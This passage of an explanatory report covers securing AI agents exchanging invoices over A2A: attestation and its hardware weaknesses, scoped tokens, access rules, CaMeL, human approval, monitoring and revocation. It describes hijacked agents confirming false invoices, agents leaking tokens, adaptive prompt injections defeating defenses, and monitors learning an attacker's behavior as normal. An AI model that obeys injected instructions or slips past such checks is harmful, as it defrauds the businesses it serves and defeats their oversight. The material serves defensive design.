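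The simulation used no attestation hardware. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's host reports what it is running, so an intruder who controls the host can falsify the report. The software also lets the organization receiving a request check the caller, but the manufacturer would need to check the agent it calls.

The limit applies to real hardware too. Bodea and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify that if a client accepts Omega's report, its result came from a genuine Omega platform. But they assume that each component still behaves as measured after it passes the check, so their model doesn't cover components that are compromised later.

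Some researchers therefore check an agent's actions instead of its software. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavioral attestation. The paper's system for supercomputers, AEGIS, records which files an agent opens, which addresses it contacts and which tools it uses, and compares these actions with limits derived from the agent's task. In tests, these limits alone caught 75% of the attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. AEGIS could catch a hijacked invoice agent that sends customer data to a stranger, but if the agent only returns "confirmed" when it shouldn't, it stays within these limits.

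### What attestation costs

The measured times range from microseconds to many seconds, mainly because the systems measure different things. *EnclaveX*, a 2026 system for confidential AI, attests both a processor and a graphics chip. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces a new report for each answer an agent gives.

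| System | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | Attest the platform | 8.3 s |
| Omega | Attest the model | 15.6 s |
| Omega | Attest the agent | 1.6 s |
| Omega | Attest one input and output | about 0.2 s |
| EnclaveX | Attest processor and graphics chip | about 1.2 s |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Produce a report on one answer | about 0.1 s |
| ATI | Run all checks on one request, without hardware or the prompt hash | about 0.0002 s |

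If Omega carried out its steps one after another, the purchasing agent would wait about 26 seconds at first contact. The platform can save most of the results, so later invoices would take about 0.2 seconds longer, which is acceptable for paying bills.

Running an agent inside a TEE also slows it down. Jin and colleagues measured delays 25–38% longer than on an ordinary machine. They also needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. This is 18.5 times the price, but only about $130 more a month for a machine that runs continuously.

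### Private prompts and rented models

A2A lets a supplier keep its agent's prompt private. Attestation can preserve that privacy because the client compares hashes and never sees the prompt. The manufacturer can detect that the prompt has changed, but it can't judge whether the approved prompt was any good. An auditor whom both companies trust would have to read the prompt to judge that.

Jin and colleagues measure only a public guardrail, a program that checks what goes into and comes out of the agent. The supplier's private agent loads afterward and is not measured. The manufacturer can verify that the guardrail ran, but the intruder's extra line in the prompt would not change the measurement. The guardrail itself would have to detect the false confirmation. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails the researchers tested, detected only 54% of unsafe content. The researchers warn against advertising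 their method as proof of safety.

Many suppliers also rent their model from another company. In the same experiments, the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. Attestation can then show which service the program is built to call, but not which model answered. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a 2026 proposal that would add certificates to A2A cards, describes this as the usual situation for models in the cloud. It suggests running the declared model again on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, which has some chance of exposing a swapped model. This check would not help much with the poisoned invoice, since the genuine model might well make the same mistake twice.

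### Updates and memory

Every update changes the approved measurement. Suppose the supplier is updating the program, the model, the prompt and two tools, and both the old and the new version of each are in use during the changeover. A single combined measurement could then have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 correct values. If the platform reports each component separately, the client needs only ten approved values, but it still has to receive them before the update goes live, or it will reject an agent that hasn't been compromised.

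Someone also has to approve the new values. In ATI, the organization that runs the agent approves them through its own certificate authority. An intruder who controls the supplier's release process could get a malicious prompt approved along with its hash, much as the TanStack attackers obtained valid build records.

An agent's memory changes too often to be checked against approved values. Omega instead encrypts the agent's long-term memory and numbers the entries, so the cloud operator can't alter them or restore an old copy without being detected. This doesn't help if the agent reads a forged letter and saves a false note about a bank account, because Omega protects that note like any other.

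### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the keys inside the processors stay secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such a key from an Intel server processor that passed Intel's own checks as fully trusted. They placed a homemade device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same ciphertext, so they could recognize repeated values and work out the key. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

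With the key, the researchers could sign a report stating that any software was running in a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer while their programs ran unprotected. Signing keys also leaked from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

The attack requires physical access to a processor, but not necessarily the supplier's. An intruder who has hacked the supplier's server could extract a key from their own machine and use it to forge the server's reports. The client can prevent this by accepting reports only from particular processors it knows are in a secure data center, but it then has to trust whoever runs the data center. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors.

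### Signed messages and results

The invoice agent can also sign each answer. JACS's *A2A Interoperability* describes signed tasks and messages that can include the signatures of earlier ones, which gives a chain of custody. If the purchasing agent signs its question and the invoice agent signs a reply linked to it, the manufacturer can prove to a third party what the supplier's agent confirmed and which question it was answering. In the poisoned invoice case, the record would also show that the thief's instruction arrived inside the manufacturer's own request.

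A compromised invoice agent can sign false confirmations just as it signs true ones. The purchasing agent checks the signature, finds it valid and pays. *AI Identity* describes the same limit for audit records in general, which accurately show what an agent did but not whether it should have done it.

Signed records become more useful when investigators can tell what software produced them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, a 2026 proposal, links each record of an action to a recent attestation report. If the supplier finds a false confirmation and the linked report shows the approved program and prompt, the supplier can look first at the invoice, the database and the agent's memory instead of searching for a changed prompt.

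The records also need protection. ATI signs each log entry and includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. When Nguyen and Husain tested the log, the check caught changed entries but missed deletions at the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Someone with the signing key could also write a whole new history. If the supplier regularly sent the latest hash to an outside log, its partners could detect both the deletions and the rewriting, at least for entries made before the last hash it sent. They would still find the false confirmation only when someone examined the records, possibly after the manufacturer had paid.

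## Limiting what a verified agent can do

Signed cards, build records and attestation help the manufacturer decide whether to deal with the supplier's invoice agent, but they don't limit the damage if the agent turns harmful after passing every check. To limit that damage, the manufacturer has to restrict what the agent can reach, treat what it sends back as untrusted and be able to cut it off quickly.

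### Identification is not permission

Identification establishes which agent is on the other end of a connection, and authorization determines what that agent may do. Companies often authorize an agent simply because they have identified it. In Kagenti, for example, an agent with a verified signature gets a permissive network policy, while an unverified agent can exchange traffic only with the cluster's control software. Red Hat calls this a coarse first layer and wants to add rules about which callers may reach which agent. Until it adds them, a hijacked agent with a valid card keeps its permissive policy.

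An agent's permissions also tend to grow. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this "authority drift". The agent inherits the access of each system it connects to, developers add tools to solve immediate problems, and nobody reviews the total. Kovalsky works for the security vendor Netskope, but government agencies give similar advice. In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies told companies to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*.

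### Two tokens for the same invoice agent

Suppose the manufacturer gives the invoice agent read access to its finance system so that the agent can compare the manufacturer's copy of an invoice with the supplier's records. The system also holds pending payments and every other supplier's invoices and bank details.

The quickest solution is a long-lived token for the whole system. Staff create it once and send it to the supplier. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says long-lived tokens are often the fastest way to get an agent working. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

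The agent may also give its token away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes several results from the security company Okta's tests of agents built on OpenClaw. One agent refused to post a token in a chat, then posted a screenshot that showed it. Another handed over a token and only afterward warned that someone should revoke it.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can issue a token for each task. This one lasts ten minutes and allows the agent only to read invoices from Example Supplies. The difference is large if an attacker takes over the invoice agent:

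| What the attacker could do | Standing token for the whole system | Ten-minute token for one supplier's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Read Example Supplies' invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Read other suppliers' invoices and prices | Yes | No |
| Read other suppliers' bank details | Yes | No |
| Replace a supplier's bank account | Yes | No |
| Release or delete a payment | Yes | No |
| Use the token after the task | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Until the ten minutes are over |
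| Confirm a false invoice | Yes | Yes |

With the second token, the attacker can read little that the supplier doesn't already have in its own records. The last row stays the same because the agent can lie without a token.

An attacker who stays in the agent also receives each new token, as with short-lived keys. A token limited to a single invoice would let the attacker read less each time.

### Passing on fewer rights at each step

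OAuth Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, is a standard way to trade one token for another. Here is how the manufacturer could use it:

1. An accountant signs in and gets a token that allows reading invoices, changing supplier records and releasing payments.
2. The purchasing agent sends this token to the manufacturer's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It gets back a token for reading invoices and preparing payments.
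3. Before it delegates the check, the purchasing agent exchanges its token for one that can only read Example Supplies' invoices, and passes that on.
4. The invoice agent proves its identity to the server and exchanges the token again. The final token lasts ten minutes and works only together with the invoice agent's own private key.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* shows what such a token could contain. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity and discovery software for agents. Adapted to the example, its sample looks like this:

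```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "accountant@manufacturer.example",
  "exp": "(ten minutes after issue)",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the invoice agent's key)" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-4711" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["read"],
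    "locations": ["https://finance.manufacturer.example"],
    "datatypes": ["invoices:example-supplies"]
  }]
}
```

`sub` names the person the agents act for. The outer `act` field names the agent now using the token, and the inner one names the agent that delegated to it. `cnf` ties the token to a key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it, but an intruder inside the invoice agent can still use the token because that agent has the key. AGNTCY's software does not yet issue these tokens.

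RFC 8693 lets the new token carry fewer rights than the original but doesn't require it. The authorization server's rules determine which rights the new token carries, and a careless configuration can pass on all of the original rights. Help Net Security's *Keycard helps developers secure autonomous AI agents with scoped access* reports that Keycard, which sells access control for agents, claims its product applies a policy at every exchange and reduces the rights at each step. The claim comes with no test results.

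The standard also treats a token exchange as a one-time event, so if the accountant's original token is revoked, the tokens derived from it may stay valid until they expire unless the company's software revokes them too.

### Task-based access control

Tokens determine which data an agent can reach. AGNTCY's task-based access control works on the tools an agent may call. An administrator writes rules for each calling agent, and each rule lists tools by name and allows or denies them. A rule can also require approval, in which case the software stops the call and sends a notification to a person's device. For the purchasing agent, the rules might be:

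| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Allow |
| `prepare_payment` | Allow |
| `change_bank_account` | Allow, needs approval |
| `delete_supplier` | Deny |

The software applies the rules at every call. If an administrator withdraws a permission, the change takes effect at the next call, even if the agent's token is still valid.

AGNTCY distinguishes between standing authority, which an agent always has, and task authority, which lasts only for one task. The current version of its software enforces only standing authority, so despite the name, it doesn't limit an agent to its task. If an attacker hijacks the purchasing agent while it is only supposed to look up a delivery date, the agent can still call `prepare_payment`.

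A second gap is that, for now, access rules take effect only when an agent calls a tool, not when it calls another agent. A tool request contains the tool's name, which software can compare with the rules, but an A2A message has no field for the skill that the client wants to use. The remote agent infers the skill from the text, so there is nothing to compare with an access rule.

AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the client declares its intended skill, actions and data. The purchasing agent would declare `check-invoice`, and the invoice agent could reject any other request. The declaration may only reduce the client's existing rights, because otherwise a dishonest client could give itself new ones.

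A remote agent may also need to enforce the permissions of the person behind the request. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, does this. Eon's remote agent reads data with the calling user's token, so an employee can't get more data through the agent than their role allows. A2A has no standard field for the user's identity, so Eon puts the user's name in the conversation identifier. This works because Eon runs the agents on both sides.

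### When an agent asks for more authority

An agent sometimes discovers in the middle of a task that it needs a right it doesn't have. A2A 1.0 has a state for this, called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Suppose the invoice agent finds that the manufacturer has stored an outdated bank account and wants to correct it:

1. The invoice agent moves its task to this state and explains what it needs.
2. The purchasing agent is working on a task for the accountant, so it moves that task to the same state and passes the request up.
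3. The accountant sees the request and approves, refuses or negotiates.
4. If the accountant approves, the authorization server issues a credential for the change.

The credential should go directly to the invoice agent over a separate channel. Ghumare explains that every agent in the chain could read a credential sent through the chain.

An agent must not treat the pause itself as permission for any operation, or assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages on the same task. A2A does not define what an approval includes, how long it lasts or how someone can revoke it. The companies have to settle these points in their own software, through the credential's issuer or in an extension.

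AGNTCY would connect its approval rules to this state. A call that needs approval would pause the A2A task instead of failing, and the person would see both the original job and the specific action. Neither the connection nor the token format for the person's answer exists yet.

A compromised agent can also use this state. A thief who controls the invoice agent can ask for access to all suppliers' bank details "to complete the check", and the purchasing agent passes the request to the accountant like any other. The standard ensures that an agent can ask someone for access, but the accountant still has to recognize that checking one invoice doesn't require those details.

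### Treating replies as untrusted input

Restricting the invoice agent's access to data doesn't stop it from sending harmful replies. In Unit 42's second demonstration, the research assistant wasn't allowed to buy shares but got the financial assistant to buy them. The purchasing agent therefore has to treat every reply as untrusted data, even after verifying the invoice agent's card.

This is fairly easy for invoices. The purchasing agent needs an invoice number, an amount, an account number and a yes or no. Ordinary code can accept a reply with exactly these fields, check that the amount is a number and discard everything else. The model never sees free text, so a hidden instruction can't reach it.

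Other tasks require free text, such as a market report or an explanation of a disputed charge. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that keeps such text away from the model that decides what the agent does. That model reads only the user's request and writes a small program that lists the steps. A second model extracts values from the untrusted text but can't call tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks steps that break the company's rules, such as sending a confidential file to an address from an outside document.

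On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, while an unprotected agent of the same kind completed 84%. The loss is modest, but someone has to write the rules. CaMeL also can't verify that an extracted value is true. If the invoice agent replies that a thief's account is the right one, CaMeL correctly records where the answer came from and passes it on.

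Defenses that rely on a model or filter to recognize an attack have done worse against attackers who prepare for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the attacks they tried, but those attacks were mostly not designed to defeat the defense being tested. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

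Even attacks that didn't adapt often got past the models in Nguyen and Husain's simulation and the filter in A2ASecBench. Such filters can block some crude attacks, but the manufacturer shouldn't let a payment depend on one.

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Help Net Security, 2026) presents guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They advise against giving one agent all three of these: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Such an agent can read a malicious instruction, fetch the data and send it away. The purchasing agent described so far has all three. The manufacturer could split it into one agent that talks to suppliers but has no access to the finance system, and another that prepares payments from checked fields and never reads suppliers' text.

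### Checking the answer against other records

Neither a narrow token nor a filter catches an answer that is simply false. The manufacturer can catch it only by comparing it with something the attacker doesn't control.

Accounts departments have long compared an invoice with the order and the record of what arrived. The purchasing agent's software can do the same before it pays, and can also check that the invoice's bank account matches the one in the supplier's contract. A thief who controls only the invoice agent can make it confirm a new account, but the software will stop the payment because the account doesn't match the contract.

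The comparison has to run in ordinary code rather than in the purchasing agent's model, because a persuasive reply might lead the model to treat the contract as out of date. The comparison also fails if the thief can change the stored account, which is another reason not to give the invoice agent a standing token for the finance system.

Genuine suppliers do change banks, so staff have to settle a mismatch by calling the supplier on a known number.

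### Approval by a person

If the manufacturer receives 1,000 invoices a month and a person spends two minutes checking each payment, the checks take about 33 hours a month. If staff check only new bank accounts, and 15 suppliers change their account each month, the checks take half an hour.

People also stop paying attention when they have to approve too much. NIST compares this to attacks in which attackers send someone login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission can have the same effect without an attacker. Someone who approves requests by reflex adds little protection, but the company's records still show that a person approved each request.

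Under the AWS and SANS guidance, every high-impact action goes to a person, however confident the agent is, and low-impact actions run unattended when the agent's confidence is high. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned series of actions in advance, which reduces interruptions. A plan can't anticipate everything, so the company has to decide what happens when the agent departs from it.

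The approver should see the actual account number and amount from the payment software, because a summary by the purchasing agent might repeat what the hijacked invoice agent sent it.

The company must also check that a person gave the approval, because an agent with its user's password could approve its own request. To prevent this, iProov, which sells face recognition, offers software that requires a live face, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A live face shows that someone was present, but not that they read the request.

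### Comparing behavior with the card

A client can check an agent's behavior against the skills listed in its signed card. The invoice agent declares one skill, checking invoices. If it asks who approves large payments, requests access to another supplier's records, or returns a file instead of a short data record, the manufacturer's software can raise an alarm. The supplier can check more of the agent's behavior because it can also record the agent's actions, as AEGIS does.

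Skill descriptions are ordinary text, so someone has to translate them into rules that software can test. A vague skill such as "helps with accounting" permits almost anything. An attacker who controls the card's wording can also declare broad skills from the start.

Monitoring software can learn an agent's normal behavior instead of relying on its card. Help Net Security reports that tools built to watch people don't work well for agents, because they flag an agent's ordinary activity as suspicious. The guidance recommends starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alarms. The agents keep running during that period, so if one is already compromised, the software may learn the attacker's behavior as normal.

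False alarms are the other cost. Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 confirmations a month, of which 10 are false. The monitoring software catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones:

```
False alarms:             0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
Share of correct alarms:  8 / (8 + 100) ≈ 7%
```

Staff would have to look into about 13 alarms for each real fraud. If the software blocks every flagged payment, about 100 genuine invoices a month go unpaid until someone clears them.

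Monitoring also finds little evidence of a problem if the agent's only unusual action is to return a false "confirmed". Similarly, the agencies' May 2026 guidance, as summarized by Zuplo, warns that when an agent with too many rights is tricked into misusing them, the logs show a trusted identity doing permitted things, which delays detection.

### How long a compromised agent stays trusted

Once someone detects the attack, the supplier can usually shut down the agent, and the manufacturer can block it. Neither step ends the danger if the attacker has copied the agent's keys and tokens. Clients that haven't heard of the attack may keep using a stored card and issuing new tokens because of it. In the worst case, such a client issues a token just before its stored card expires:

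```
exposure = detection delay + lifetime of the stored card + lifetime of the token
```

In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen tokens 12 days after the first known use. The first three rows of the table below use 12 days as the detection delay. The other figures are assumptions.

| Detection delay | Stored card | Token | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 1 day | 1 year | 378 days |
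| 12 days | 1 day | 10 minutes | 13 days and 10 minutes |
| 12 days | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 12 days, 1 hour and 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 2 hours and 10 minutes |

Replacing the one-year token is by far the largest improvement. After that, almost all the exposure comes from the detection delay, so shortening tokens further hardly helps. A company with ten-minute tokens would gain more from better monitoring than from one-minute tokens.

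The calculation assumes that nobody revokes the token and that the finance system accepts it until it expires. If the finance system instead checks with a decision service at every call, as AGNTCY's does for tools, the manufacturer can end the access as soon as it learns of the attack. However, payments then stop whenever the decision service is down.

Many companies can't react that quickly. In a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, which Zuplo cites, 60% of organizations said they couldn't quickly stop a misbehaving agent, and 63% couldn't restrict agents to their purpose. Kiteworks sells products for this problem, so the figures deserve some caution. Cloud providers already offer many of the tools needed to limit agents. AWS documents short-lived credentials, upper limits on what each agent role can do, and temporary extra rights that its software withdraws automatically.

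### Where the standards stand

NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). The paper asked companies and researchers how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent can prove that it acts for someone else, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded. It suggested building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE.

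The paper covers agents inside a company, where the company has more control. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the first phase doesn't cover cases where a manufacturer receives answers from another company's agent over A2A.

NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said respondents were divided on whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, with more favoring extensions. The center has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI.

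In October 2026, NIST followed up with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should not depend on which actions its model attempts. The principles also include human involvement when the stakes rise and records that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

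Companies that answered a separate NIST request about securing agents want revocation at machine speed, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The IETF is working on related problems, and Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at its San Francisco meeting, where one session dealt with tracing delegated actions. One IETF draft, Transaction Tokens, would carry the context of a request through a chain of programs within one organization. Between organizations, the manufacturer and the supplier still have to agree on what an approval covers and how quickly each must tell the other about a break-in.
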